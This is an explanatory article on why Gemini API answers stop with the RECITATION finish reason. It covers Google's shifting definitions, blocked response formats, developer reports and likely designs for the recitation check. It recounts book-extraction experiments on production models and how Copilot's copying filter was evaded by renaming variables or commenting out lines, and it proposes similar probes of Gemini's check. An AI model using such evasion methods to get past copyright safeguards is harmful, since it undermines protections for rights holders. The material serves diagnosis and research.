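# Gemini API responses halted with the RECITATION finish reason

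## What the RECITATION finish reason is

RECITATION is a label in responses from Gemini, Google's family of large language models. It marks an answer that stopped because it looked too much like existing text. Developers send Gemini a request (the prompt) and receive a structured response. Most responses contain an answer and a note that the model finished normally, but a response with the RECITATION label contains a cut-off answer or none at all. Developers have reported the label since early 2024, often while working on text that they owned or that anybody may copy, such as their own web pages, government documents, or their users' contracts. Google has not described in detail the process that assigns the label (the recitation check).

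Developers access Gemini through two main interfaces. The Gemini Developer API is Google's direct interface and requires a key from Google AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying out models. Vertex AI, also called Agent Platform on Google's 2026 pages, is Google Cloud's interface to the same models for business customers. RECITATION occurs on both, but Google defines it differently for each.

### How a model produces an answer

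A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 steps. According to Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, a Vertex AI response can include the token chosen at each step and a list of the most likely tokens with their log probabilities. The chosen token may not be on that list.

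Temperature is a number that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The model gives each possible token *i* a score *z_i*, and at temperature *T* the token's probability is exp(*z_i*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*/*T*) over all tokens *j*. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the likelier token's probability rises to about 0.99, and near 0 the model picks it almost every time. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* gives a temperature range of 0.0 to 1.0, but Google's *Release notes* for 21 July 2026 list the setting as deprecated.

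A developer can wait for the whole answer or use streaming, where the API sends the answer in pieces as the model produces it. With streaming, a user may have read several paragraphs before the answer breaks off. Developers can also use grounding, which means giving the model search results or stored files to base its answer on.

### Finish reasons

The finish reason field records why the model stopped producing tokens and stays empty while generation continues. In June 2024, Google listed six values for the Gemini Developer API, one of them an unused default. By late October 2026, the API's reference page, *Generating content*, listed 23, including a separate IMAGE_RECITATION for images.

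STOP, the ordinary case, means the model reached a natural end or a stop sequence the developer specified. MAX_TOKENS means the answer hit the length limit in the request, and raising the limit may fix this. SAFETY means a filter flagged the content as harmful. Developers can partly control that filter through safety settings, which are thresholds for categories such as harassment and hate speech. OTHER covers unknown reasons.

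RECITATION concerns where the text may have come from, and harmless text can trigger it. In *How to translate "finish_reason": 4 from GenerateContentResponse into something meaningful?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer described using gemini-1.5-flash-001 to extract information from scientific papers. Some of the papers discussed drug abuse and had drawn warnings about dangerous content, so the developer set that filter to block only high-risk material. Five of the 30 papers still failed, and the only explanation given was the number 4. Another forum member found in the source code of Google's Python library that 3 means SAFETY and 4 means RECITATION. Relaxing the safety filter was reasonable for the drug papers, but it didn't help with these five because a different filter had stopped them.

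### Memorised text and copied text

A model can reproduce existing text because it memorised the text in training. Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to the actual next token across a huge body of writing. If a passage occurs often enough in that writing, the model may give nearly all the probability to the true continuation at every step and so reproduce the passage word for word. Small differences in these probabilities compound quickly. If the true next token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 50 steps, the model produces the whole run about 60% of the time; at 0.9, it does so about once in 200 attempts.

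Commercial models can reproduce long passages from published books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly asked several models to continue a book. xAI's Grok 3 produced verbatim text from George Orwell's *1984* until the 24th request, when it declined and offered to continue the story in a way that respected the source. In early trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the API returned an empty response after a number of turns, with metadata linking to Google's documentation on guardrails against reciting copyrighted material.

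The model wrote Grok's refusal, but Gemini's response contained no text, which suggests that something outside the model withheld the answer, even though Google Cloud's definitions describe the model as having "stopped generating". Neither a refusal nor an empty response shows where memorisation ends. The researchers make this point about OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which may refuse at the end of a first chapter and still have memorised later ones.

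Copying from the prompt requires no such memory. The model predicts each word from text that includes the prompt, so when the task is to correct a paragraph's spelling, the most likely next word is nearly always the next word of that paragraph. The same tends to happen in tasks that quote or closely follow a document. In *finishReason*, a 2026 forum post, Daniel described a legal assistant built on gemini-3-flash-preview that summarises and analyses contracts, leases and police reports. Users upload these documents, and the software passes much of their text to the model verbatim. One prompt had 255,707 tokens, and the response recorded 347 tokens of output before the RECITATION stop.

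Grounding gives a model more text to copy. In *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, a user of File Search, Google's tool for querying stored documents, reported answers that were cut off or never arrived because of recitation. All the files were the user's own. The same prompt failed consistently, so chance in token sampling is not a good explanation.

In other cases, the prompt contains nothing to copy. A developer in the Google Cloud community thread *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* got this finish reason after giving the login details of a test database and asking for PHP code. Any match must have come from training or occurred because programmers write such code in much the same way.

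Memorised and copied passages look the same in the output, so a program that compares an answer with a store of existing text will find the same match in both cases. Checking the prompt as well would identify many of the copies, but some cases would remain ambiguous. Halas, in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, was trying to translate or modify material from Halas's own website, and every source that Gemini cited was a link to that site. The words were in the prompt. If Google had also trained the model on the site, they were in the training data too, and inspecting the output could not show which of the two the model had drawn on.

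### Google's definitions

Google defines RECITATION in several places, and the definitions differ. The wording for the Gemini Developer API has hardly changed since June 2024. The wording for Vertex AI depends on the client library. Google Cloud's Node.js documentation still showed in March 2026 the definition that its Python documentation had used in 2024. *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* shows that Google Cloud had changed the Python definition by then or soon after. Google has another definition for the Interactions API, which it launched in December 2025 and for which it lists recitation as an error code.

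| Where the wording appears | Date | Wording | What it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Developer API reference (Google; Google) | June 2024; October 2026 | "flagged for recitation reasons" | Nothing beyond the label itself |
| Vertex AI library for Python (Google Cloud) | 2024 | "flagged for unauthorized citations" | Missing permission |
| Vertex AI library for Node.js (Google Cloud) | March 2026 | "flagged for unauthorized citations" | Missing permission |
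| Vertex AI library for Python (Google Cloud) | May 2026 | "potentially contains copyright violations" | Infringement |
| Vertex AI response reference (Google Cloud) | 2026 | "may be a recitation from a source" | Resemblance |
| Interactions API error codes (Google) | 2026 | "Copyright or recitation restrictions blocked the request" | A rule, with or without copyright |
| Troubleshooting guide (Google) | Undated | "may resemble certain data" | Resemblance |
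| Message in a blocked response (Daniel) | 2026 | "resembles existing copyrighted works" | Resemblance to protected text |

A program can measure how closely two texts resemble each other. Whether a use is permitted depends on who is asking and what the owner has allowed. Whether it infringes is a legal question that also depends on whether copyright protects the text and whether an exception applies. A pirated novel would resemble an existing text, lack permission and infringe copyright, while a company's own manual, run through Gemini for proofreading, meets only the first of these descriptions.

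The wording affects what developers do next. Halas had read the version about copyright violations and reasonably asked how to identify as the owner of the content. A description based on resemblance would not prompt that question, because a text matches its source no matter who submits it. Martin_Phee, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, was parsing documents that the US Food and Drug Administration publishes on its website, and Gemini cited a patent application as the source of the match. The developer had not used the application and regarded it as free of copyright, so it is unclear whose authorisation could have been missing.

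The label most plausibly means that the output resembles existing text, because a request gives the check little else to go on. A Gemini Developer API request has fields for the prompt, tools, safety settings and generation options, among others, but Google documents none for stating who owns a text or under what licence. The check may take some account of the source's status, since a citation in Vertex AI has a field for the source's licence. But it has no evident way to learn what rights the user has, and without that information it cannot establish that permission is missing or that anyone has infringed.

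Google's reference for the Gemini Developer API also gives a narrower account in its description of citation metadata, which identifies a source and the part of the output said to match it. There Google describes the matching passages as "recited" from copyrighted material in the model's training data. This description of memorisation fits the book experiments well but Daniel's leases and police reports poorly, unless the training data also included copies of them or of their standard clauses.

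### Reports by model generation

Gemini 1.0 became available to developers on 13 December 2023 under the model name gemini-pro, and reports of RECITATION followed in early 2024. In the thread *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, a developer using gemini-pro sometimes received no candidates (the answers in a response) and asked which parameter would make the model answer anyway. The thread drew 16 replies and about 19,700 views, so the problem evidently affected more than one person's software.

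Gemini 1.5 came to the API in April and May 2024, and the five failed scientific papers and the FDA documents both date from this generation. The FDA case involved gemini-1.5-flash-002, which Google released on 24 September 2024. Martin_Phee had processed about 24,000 PDFs, including 3,000 without trouble on the day before the errors began, and had not changed the prompt in a long time. Either a change on Google's side or a new batch of documents that happened to resemble existing text would explain the sudden onset, but the post does not give enough detail to choose between them.

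Gemini 2.0 followed in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in March 2025. *Extracting books from production language models* reports empty responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are unusual in this record because the researchers were deliberately trying to extract copyrighted books, which is presumably what Google built the guardrail to prevent.

The first Gemini 3 model appeared on 18 November 2025, and gemini-3-flash-preview followed a month later. Daniel reported that RECITATION stops kept recurring on that model and were becoming more common, but gave no count. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released on 19 May 2026, is the newest model with a documented case. A developer's log in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* shows a request on 18 June 2026 with a batch of 500 records and a 58,851-token prompt. The first attempt returned an empty response labelled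 RECITATION.

Google has since released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, between July and September 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another Gemini 4 model on 18 November. No developer appears to have publicly reported RECITATION on Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 4 so far, and it is unclear whether anyone has on 3.6 or 3.7 Flash. The lack of reports is weak evidence of a change because the models are so new. Google still lists RECITATION in the API reference, and the sample code on that page already calls Gemini 3.8 Flash.

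## What a blocked response contains

A Gemini response arrives as JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, which can be nested. According to Google Cloud, a Vertex AI response has a list of candidates, the model version, a creation time, an identifier, token counts and sometimes feedback on the prompt. The Gemini Developer API uses a similar layout. The finish reason is inside the candidate, so a program has to look there to learn that Google blocked the answer.

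*Google example API call fails with "RECITATION"* (johann-petrak, 2024) is a bug report that includes both a blocked and a normal response to the same prompt. The user ran Google's sample command for testing a new API key, which sent "Explain how AI works" to gemini-1.5-flash-latest. The blocked response contained one candidate with no text and only two fields, the finish reason RECITATION and the candidate's position in the list, 0. The token counts were four for the prompt and four in total.

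Thirteen days later, another contributor ran the same command about 20 times and could not reproduce the block. The normal response had a content field with the text, the finish reason STOP, and four safety ratings, all negligible. It used four tokens for the prompt and 504 for the answer.

### Missing text, finish messages and citations

In a normal candidate, the content field holds a list of parts, which contain the text, and a role, which identifies the model as the writer. Blocked candidates vary in how much of this they keep. johann-petrak's candidate had no content field, while those in Daniel's legal-assistant report and the File Search report had an empty one (`{}`). In *How to get finishReason value*, GeekTNT posted the result of a blocked request and said that such blocks happened when translating copyrighted text, for example. The content field in that result had a role and an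 empty list of parts, though the PHP library that printed it may have added both.

A missing content field does not show that a response was blocked for recitation, because responses with other finish reasons can lack the field too. In *Missing content field when finishReason is other than STOP*, jelni (2024) describes sending "hi!" to gemini-pro with output limited to one token. The response should have contained that token, but it had no content field and its finish reason was MAX_TOKENS. By jelni's account, this began between 12 and 14 January 2024. Another developer in the same discussion received a candidate with no content and the finish reason OTHER.

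A candidate can also have a finish message, which Google Cloud defines as a more detailed description of why the model stopped. Daniel's response had one, but the part Daniel quoted does not name a particular work. The responses from johann-petrak and the File Search user had no message.

When citation metadata is present, Vertex AI has fields for each source's web address, title, licence and publication date, and for the start and end of the matching passage. An older reference page for the Gemini Developer API, Google's *Method*, lists only the address, the licence and the start and end positions, and describes the licence as that of a GitHub project. GeekTNT's blocked response had four sources. The candidates that johann-petrak, Daniel and the File Search user posted had none, so those developers could not tell what Gemini's output had matched.

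The Developer API measures the two positions in bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Hebrew letter takes two, so a program that treats the positions as character counts will mark the wrong passage in a Hebrew text. If the API has withheld the text, the program has no passage to mark, but the difference between the positions should still give the length of the match, which helps a developer work out whether a phrase or a whole page caused the block.

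### Token counts in the File Search report

The usage metadata lists separate token counts for the prompt, the answer, any tool results and the model's thinking, which is reasoning that newer Gemini models produce before they answer. Google Cloud defines the total as the sum of these four counts.

The user in *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* thought that Gemini had spent enough tokens for a full answer. The prompt had 24 tokens, the tool results 162 and the thinking 584:

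24 + 162 + 584 = 770

The response reported a total of 770 tokens, with none left for the answer, and had no field for answer tokens. About three-quarters of the tokens were for thinking. The counts therefore don't support the idea that Gemini wrote a full answer and then withheld it.

The token counts also don't rule out that the model in the File Search case had generated some answer text before the block. johann-petrak's blocked response also had no answer tokens, and its model did not produce thinking. Google defines RECITATION as a judgement on generated content, so that model had presumably generated something that the API left out of the count. The same may have happened with File Search. The check may instead have examined the thinking itself, but Google does not document this. The counts also don't show whether Google charged for the 770 tokens.

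### The legal assistant

Daniel's response had 347 answer tokens but an empty content field, probably because the answer was streamed. Daniel's software received answers in pieces through the AI SDK, Vercel's library for building AI applications, and the blocks came partway through. The JSON that Daniel posted is probably the last piece, with the 347 tokens of text in earlier ones. That is roughly 250 English words, a short opening for an analysis of a prompt more than 700 times as long.

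The empty content field then caused a second failure. Client libraries often check each response against a schema, which lists the required fields and their types. By Daniel's account, the AI SDK's schema required a role and the blocked candidate had none, so the library threw a type validation error instead of passing on the finish reason. Daniel's users saw a generic error message. A developer who looked only at the validation error would suspect a fault in the library or a change in Google's format rather than a text match.

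Daniel asked Google whether it intended to omit the role, and suggested including one or adopting a clearer structure for blocked responses. Until the format is consistent, a client is safer if it treats the content field, the role and the parts as optional and reads the finish reason before looking for text. A streaming client also needs to keep the pieces it has already received. In March 2024, jelni similarly recommended streaming the answer and joining every piece except the last, which seemed to be the only one affected.

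Libraries can also hide a block by reporting success. A developer, astralhpi, found that a library that converts Gemini's responses into another format silently dropped Google's filtering information, so client programs always saw the finish reason "stop", even when Google had filtered the answer for safety. The fix astralhpi proposed also added several finish reasons missing from the library's tables, including the one for image recitation. With either kind of fault, a developer needs Google's original response to find out what happened, so it is worth logging.

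Daniel also worried that frequent RECITATION stops might look like abuse and affect the account's standing, quotas or rate limits. No documented response field indicates such an effect.

### Blocked prompts

Google's filters can also reject a prompt before the model receives it. According to a Vertex AI guide that Google last updated in August 2025, the response then has no candidates but includes prompt feedback that explains the block. If a filter blocks the answer instead, the response has no prompt feedback, and it includes a candidate with a finish reason but no content. The Developer API follows a similar rule. Google says it returns either all the requested candidates or none, and it returns none only when something is wrong with the prompt.

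Google Cloud's list of reasons for blocking a prompt includes safety, prohibited content, blocklisted terms and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, but not recitation. According to the documentation, then, a user can submit a copyrighted text without triggering a recitation block, but Gemini's output can trigger one if it resembles that text. In a streamed response, Google Cloud sends prompt feedback only with the first chunk, whereas a recitation block can come later.

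To tell whether a prompt was blocked, a program should look for a block reason inside the prompt feedback, because the feedback can be present even when the prompt was accepted. jelni's response from January 2024 included prompt feedback with safety ratings, although Gemini had accepted the prompt and stopped only because it reached the token limit.

### Recitation as an error in the Interactions API

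The interface that all these developers used does not treat a recitation block as a failed request. Google's list of HTTP errors for that interface covers problems such as malformed requests, exceeded limits and server faults, but not recitation. A program that checks only whether the request succeeded will go on to look for an answer, and may crash or show a blank page.

The newer Interactions API treats the block as an error. The error object contains a message and the code "recitation", or a separate code for images, and Google advises developers to modify the input and retry. Error codes in the older interface are numbers such as 400, but here they are words, so a program can test for "recitation" directly. This is safer than testing the HTTP status, because Google gives a status for ordinary errors such as an exceeded rate limit but none for recitation.

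Programs that stream responses need more changes. Google's *Streaming interactions* explains that the API sends a series of events. The first announces the interaction, later ones deliver pieces of thinking or text, and a final one marks completion and includes the token counts. Errors have their own type of event. A program that waits for a candidate with a finish reason will never receive one, so it has to handle the error event and any text already on the user's screen. Google does not specify whether a completion event follows an error. If none does, the program may also lose the token counts.

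The citations may also disappear. The documented error object has no field for sources, so a developer in GeekTNT's position might learn that recitation was the cause without getting the four sources.

Google's documentation leaves some details unclear. The API reference page includes an error field inside the model's output, where the code is an integer instead of a word. It also lists several possible statuses for an interaction, including "failed" and "incomplete", but does not specify which one applies to a recitation block. The sample error in the streaming guide has the code "gateway_timeout", which is missing from Google's list of codes, so a client program needs a fallback for codes it does not recognise.

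### Empty answers marked STOP

Some responses contain no answer even though the finish reason is STOP. The user who started the thread *finishReason STOP but parts is missing inside candidate* reported this for 70–80% of requests to gemini-2.5-pro over almost two weeks. The prompts combined documents with text. In the response the user posted, the content field had a role but no parts. The total of 12,888 tokens consisted of 12,875 prompt tokens and 13 thinking tokens, so none were counted for an answer.

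The user ruled out content filtering because every safety rating was negligible, but those ratings cover only harmful content and could not have revealed a text match. The failures affected many kinds of content and the same prompt sometimes worked, which is better evidence against a match. The user later moved to Vertex AI and had no further trouble.

A more systematic test points to the same conclusion. *Gemini 3.0 Pro preview with empty response.text* (2025) reports sending 100 videos to each of three models five times. On gemini-3-pro-preview, five of the 500 requests used thousands of thinking tokens and ended with STOP but returned no answer. All five failures came in the fifth run, so the same videos had produced answers in the first four. A temporary fault at Google would explain this more easily than a resemblance to existing text, which should have caused failures in the earlier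 runs too.

| Report | Model | Finish reason | Content field | Thinking tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| johann-petrak | gemini-1.5-flash-latest | RECITATION | Missing | None recorded | None recorded |
| *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* | Not stated | RECITATION | Empty | 584 | None recorded |
| Daniel | gemini-3-flash-preview | RECITATION | Empty | Not given | 347 |
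| *finishReason STOP but parts is missing inside candidate* | gemini-2.5-pro | STOP | Role only | 13 | None recorded |
| *Gemini 3.0 Pro preview with empty response.text* | gemini-3-pro-preview | STOP | No answer text | 2,834 to 6,401 | None recorded |

Token counts do not distinguish a recitation block from an empty STOP response, since thinking without an answer occurs in both. Checking for an empty content field is not enough either. In *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, a Vertex AI user described responses in which Gemini had marked every part as thinking. The finish reason is the only documented way to tell a recitation block from these failures, and a program should count an empty STOP response as a separate kind of error.

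Google may sometimes block matching text and label the result STOP. A developer in the thread *Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview* suspected this after gemini-3-pro-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned empty answers to diffs from well-known open-source projects. A diff lists the changes between two versions of a file, usually with some unchanged lines around them. The developer had turned off blocking in every safety category, and the usage data often showed that Gemini had consumed tokens. The suspicion is reasonable because popular open-source code has many public copies and a model discussing a diff is likely to quote it. But the post gives no failure rate and no comparison with private code.

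Other users in the thread got empty responses on quite different material, and some of their observations are hard to explain by a text match. One user, who was reading text from images with gemini-3-flash-preview, opened a second account and ran the same code in parallel with both API keys. The new key returned no empty responses in 1,000 video frames and was five times faster, while the old key returned hundreds. A comparison with existing text should not depend on the key. Another user found that lowering the thinking level from high to medium solved the problem. One reply attributed the empty responses to a second layer of checks intercepting the output, and another to the model's lack of confidence in reading images, but neither gave evidence.

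These observations make a fault in Google's service or in the thinking stage the better explanation for most of the cases in the thread, but the cause is still unclear for the open-source diffs. A developer could investigate by sending diffs of similar length from famous projects and from unpublished code, several times each, with the same key and thinking level. If only the diffs from famous projects produced empty responses, a hidden text match would be much more likely.

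## What the check appears to compare

The recitation check most likely searches stored documents for passages that also appear in Gemini's output. Google has published part of a data format for such a search, and several blocked responses included links to web pages. The check could instead be a model trained to judge resemblance, or it could react to very predictable output. Either alternative explains some of the reports but not the links.

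### What Google has disclosed

Google's developer guides contain little information about the check. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI*, last updated in September 2025, covers safety scores and the limitations of language models but not how Google detects recitation. The documentation for the Vertex AI client libraries is more detailed. According to Google (2024), it generates its Ruby library automatically from its published API description, so the library's documentation can include data types that the guides omit. The Ruby definitions discussed here predate 26 May 2024, and Google may have changed the check since then.

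Google's *Class* reference page for the library's filter results includes an "Aida recitation checker", without explaining the name, and lists it separately from a safety filter, a blocklist and a language filter. Google combines the results of all four to decide whether to withhold a text from the user.

The checker divides a text into segments and assigns each one an action: BLOCK, CITE or NO_ACTION. Google applies the most severe action to the whole text, so one segment marked BLOCK can block a long and otherwise original answer. NO_ACTION means that the text "is not found in any source", which suggests that the checker runs a search.

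Other definitions also suggest a search. Google's *Class* page for segments has fields for the dataset a segment came from, the number of documents that contain it, and its start and end positions. The *Class* page for source documents has fields for web addresses, GitHub repositories, Wikipedia articles, books, scientific papers, news articles, podcasts and YouTube videos. It also has fields for examples from LaMDA and Meena, two earlier Google chatbots, so parts of the system are probably older than Gemini.

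The format has separate lists of results for "training" and "dynamic" segments. Google doesn't define "dynamic", but the term may refer to material that the model receives with a request, such as search results. Source documents also have a flag for text that came from the user's prompt, so Google's software could record that Gemini had copied a passage from the prompt, which would be a sensible reason not to block it. It's unclear from the definitions whether the check uses the flag this way, but the many blocks on users' own documents suggest that it often doesn't.

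The definitions also leave out the method of comparison, the minimum length of a match and the rule for choosing between BLOCK and CITE. The source's licence and a flag showing whether a document is "opted out" might matter, but Google doesn't explain how it uses either.

In the documentation of a library for the programming language Elixir, Google notes that a segment's source details are filled in when its action is CITE. A segment marked BLOCK might then have none, which may explain why many blocked responses name no source. If a blocked answer also contained a segment marked CITE, the developer could see a source for a passage that had not caused the block. The patent application that Gemini cited to Martin_Phee may therefore not be the document that stopped the FDA extraction.

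### A published method for matching text

A check of this kind has to search a very large store of text while the user waits. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to do this. Seven of its eight authors worked at Google Research, but there is no evidence that Gemini uses their method.

The method divides a model's training text into overlapping runs of ten tokens, called 10-grams, and stores them in a compact structure called a Bloom filter. As the model writes, the system looks up the 10-gram that each new token would complete. If the filter contains it, the system chooses a different token and the answer continues. The researchers also describe a simpler design, retroactive censoring, which compares finished text with the training data and rejects any match. RECITATION blocks look more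 like the second design, because Gemini's answer stops instead of continuing with a different token.

A Bloom filter is a row of *m* bits, all initially 0, with *k* hash functions that each convert a piece of text into a position in the row. To store a 10-gram, the system computes its *k* positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up a 10-gram, it reads the bits at that 10-gram's positions. If any of them is 0, the filter has never stored that 10-gram. If all of them are 1, it probably has, although other entries may have set the same bits.

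After the system has stored *n* entries, the probability that a given bit is still 0 is about e^(−*kn*/*m*). The probability that all *k* bits are 1 for a 10-gram that the system never stored is therefore about:

(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

With 10 bits per entry and seven hash functions, *kn*/*m* is 0.7 and the error rate is about 0.8%. A 300-token answer contains 291 10-grams, so if one hit were enough to block an answer, these errors would block about 91% of entirely original answers of that length. A practical filter would need either a much lower error rate or a rule that requires several hits in a row. The chance of five independent errors in a row starting at a given position is about four in 100 billion.

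Bloom filters save a lot of space. Ippolito and colleagues stored every 10-gram from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of training text, in a 40.5-gigabyte filter. Leaving out rarer 10-grams, which a model is less likely to memorise, reduced the filter to 1.6 gigabytes.

The RECITATION finish reason doesn't show that Google keeps full copies of books. London Freelance's *Once more, with feeling* quotes researchers who inferred that it does, after they gave several models plot summaries and tried to get the text of the books back. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response with that finish reason. But a Bloom filter can recognise a passage without storing its words. Google would need more than a plain Bloom filter to supply web addresses and document counts, but it could attach those details to hashes instead of keeping the full text.

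### Lookup errors and harmless matches

A filter can wrongly block text in two ways. In a lookup error, the filter reports a match for text that isn't in its store. In a harmless match, the text is in the store, but nobody could reasonably object to its reuse. Both are false positives for the user, who was entitled to the answer.

Increasing the memory to 20 bits per entry, with 14 hash functions, cuts the lookup error rate from 0.8% to about 0.007%. Even a filter with no lookup errors would produce harmless matches, because common phrases appear in the stored documents. Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that their filter removes common phrases of ten tokens or more.

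Harmless matches should be common. In 2025 Aerni, Rando and colleagues measured how much of popular chatbots' responses to ordinary requests, such as for a letter or a tutorial, overlaps with existing text, and found that the overlap reached 15% for some kinds of request. Blocking every short overlap would make a chatbot almost useless, so Google presumably requires longer matches or allows some of them.

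The number of documents that contain a segment might help identify harmless matches. A phrase that appears in 100,000 documents is often a stock expression that nobody owns. But a high count alone doesn't show that a match is harmless, because the lyrics of a popular song may also appear on thousands of websites and may well be under copyright.

### Blocks on ordinary prompts

The hardest reports to explain involve requests with no obvious connection to copyrighted material. In *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, one developer reported that Vertex AI failed with finish reason 4, the number for RECITATION, on "Count from 1 to 100, print numbers as words" and "List 30 cities". Another developer got a recitation error after asking "What is information security?" Neither said how many times they had tried.

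A halt during counting is easy to explain as a match with stored text. Written out in English, the numbers from one to one hundred contain 864 letters, and only one order is correct, so any web page that lists them will match Gemini's answer apart from punctuation and layout. By comparison, a 2022 filter in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot blocked suggestions with an overlap of roughly 150 characters, according to Ippolito and colleagues.

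A list of cities allows more variation, but a model asked for 30 of them will probably choose famous ones. If it ranks them by population, long stretches could match the many published rankings. An answer about information security could also match if it began with a standard definition that textbooks and company websites repeat. These explanations are plausible, but nobody can check them because the developers didn't post the blocked text.

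The PHP request from the same thread asked for a database connection and a table called "users" with fields for an identifier, username, password and email address. The developer specified nearly every name and data type. The most obvious command to create the table has about 120 characters, and the usual code to connect to the database would take the total past 150. Thousands of tutorials probably contain very similar code.

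The PHP prompt that failed through the API got an answer on Gemini's website. Google may apply the check differently in the two products, or the website may have produced slightly different code, but one attempt on each is too few to tell.

Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) gives the model more text to copy. *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* describes a developer using gemini-1.5-pro-preview-0409 to make users' code follow coding standards. Several requests returned no answer, only the finish reason RECITATION and citation metadata with a link. The link suggests that the check matched the output to a stored document. The code may have come from a public project, or the refactoring may have made it more like one.

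Google's own sample prompt, "Explain how AI works", also failed in September 2024. An explanation of AI can begin in many ways, but introductory articles about it share many phrases. The response johann-petrak received was empty, so it doesn't show whether such a phrase caused the failure. *RECITATION stops for random generations or public info* also reports blocks on harmless or public-domain output from a then-new Flash model, but gives no examples.

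The table compares the three explanations. "Partly" means that the explanation depends on details missing from the report.

| Blocked output | Model | Match with stored text | Learned classifier | Predictable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 1 to 100 in words | Version not stated | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 30 cities | Version not stated | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Answer to "What is information security?" | Not stated | Partly | Partly | Partly |
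| PHP database function | Not stated | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Refactored code, with a link | gemini-1.5-pro-preview-0409 | Yes | Not the link | Not the link |
| Repeated syllables from noisy audio | Not stated | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Answer to "Explain how AI works" | gemini-1.5-flash-latest | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Reports on longer documents are better evidence for matching than these short prompts. One developer in *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* used gemini-1.5-flash to extract and categorise information from job descriptions, and about 95% of the requests failed. The developer blamed web sources containing all or part of the same descriptions. This explanation is likely, because employers often post a vacancy on several websites. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a developer extracting text from documents found that some blocked responses included a link to the same text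 on the open web.

### A learned classifier

Google could detect recitation with a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. It could train the classifier on copied and original passages, then block any answer with a high enough score. The classifier wouldn't need to find a particular source, which would explain why some blocks come without citations and why Google says only that the output "may resemble" other data.

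According to Google, its safety filter could block a text if a classifier's score for derogatory, sexual, toxic or violent content exceeded a threshold. The recitation result in the same format has no such score. It contains segments, source documents and counts, which a classifier could not supply without a separate search.

A classifier could still have a smaller role, deciding which matches to block and which to cite after a search has found them. Google's definitions are compatible with this design but provide no direct evidence for it.

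The best argument for something looser than word-for-word matching is that GeekTNT reported blocks when translating copyrighted text. A new French translation of an English page shares almost no word sequences with the original, so literal matching can explain such a block only if the output keeps some of the original wording or resembles an existing translation. That is quite possible for a famous book but less likely for an obscure web page. A search could also compare meanings instead of words, by converting passages into lists of numbers that are similar when the passages mean similar things. This could match text across languages and still identify a source.

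An experiment on Copilot suggests how to tell literal matching from a looser comparison. Ippolito and colleagues asked Copilot to complete the well-known fast inverse square root function from the video game *Quake*, and Copilot's filter blocked the answer. When they translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot completed the function with French names and the filter didn't block it. Putting a comment symbol before each line also got the function past the filter.

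A developer could try the same with Gemini, using a public-domain text. If Gemini regularly blocked the original but allowed systematically reworded versions, the check would probably depend on literal matches. If it also blocked the reworded versions, the comparison would have to be looser. Each version would need many attempts, since the same prompt can give different results.

### Predictable and repeated output

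The check might look for long runs of near-certain tokens instead of comparing the answer with stored text. Such runs often mean that a model has memorised the passage. This would explain the blocks on counting and standard PHP code, where the next token is usually easy to predict.

The most suggestive report comes from a developer in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, who found that transcriptions of noisy recordings often ended with RECITATION at a temperature of 0. The output contained long repetitions such as "na na na" or "a a a a". Once a model has repeated a syllable several times, another repetition becomes very likely, and at a temperature of 0 the model has little chance of stopping. The developer reported that raising the temperature to 1 solved the problem.

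Matching against stored text can explain the same report. The developer thought the repeated pattern must appear many times in the training data, and a 10-gram filter would be especially likely to flag such repetition. Suppose "na" is one token and the filter has stored a run of ten. An output of 500 repetitions then contains 491 10-grams, all identical to the stored one. The filter would find 491 consecutive matches even if no document contained more than ten repetitions. If the lookup matched a 10-gram by mistake, repetition would also reproduce that error at every position. A higher temperature would help by breaking up the pattern.

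Predictability doesn't explain the blocks in general, because many predictable answers get through. Text that a model copies from a PDF is highly predictable, yet Martin_Phee had processed about 24,000 PDFs before the blocks became a problem. If long runs of near-certain tokens were enough to trigger the check, most of those files should have failed.

It would also be a poor test of whether a model was reproducing its training text, because a model can accurately reproduce a text when that exact text was absent from its training. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, researchers found passages that a model could complete word for word, removed them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them, though in some cases near-duplicates had remained in the data.

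Matching and predictability are hard to separate in practice, because people often write predictable text in the same way. A developer could separate them better by asking Gemini to repeat a long list of random words from the prompt, since the repeated list would be easy to predict but absent from the web. If the check regularly blocked such lists, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't search stored documents.

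### Why identical prompts sometimes pass

A prompt can fail once and succeed the next time because Gemini may write a different answer, which gives the check different text to compare. A developer in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* noted that sending the same prompt again may avoid the block. The fault could be fairly common even though johann-petrak had roughly 20 successful runs after the failure. If one answer in ten triggered the check, 20 successes in a row would happen about 12% of the time.

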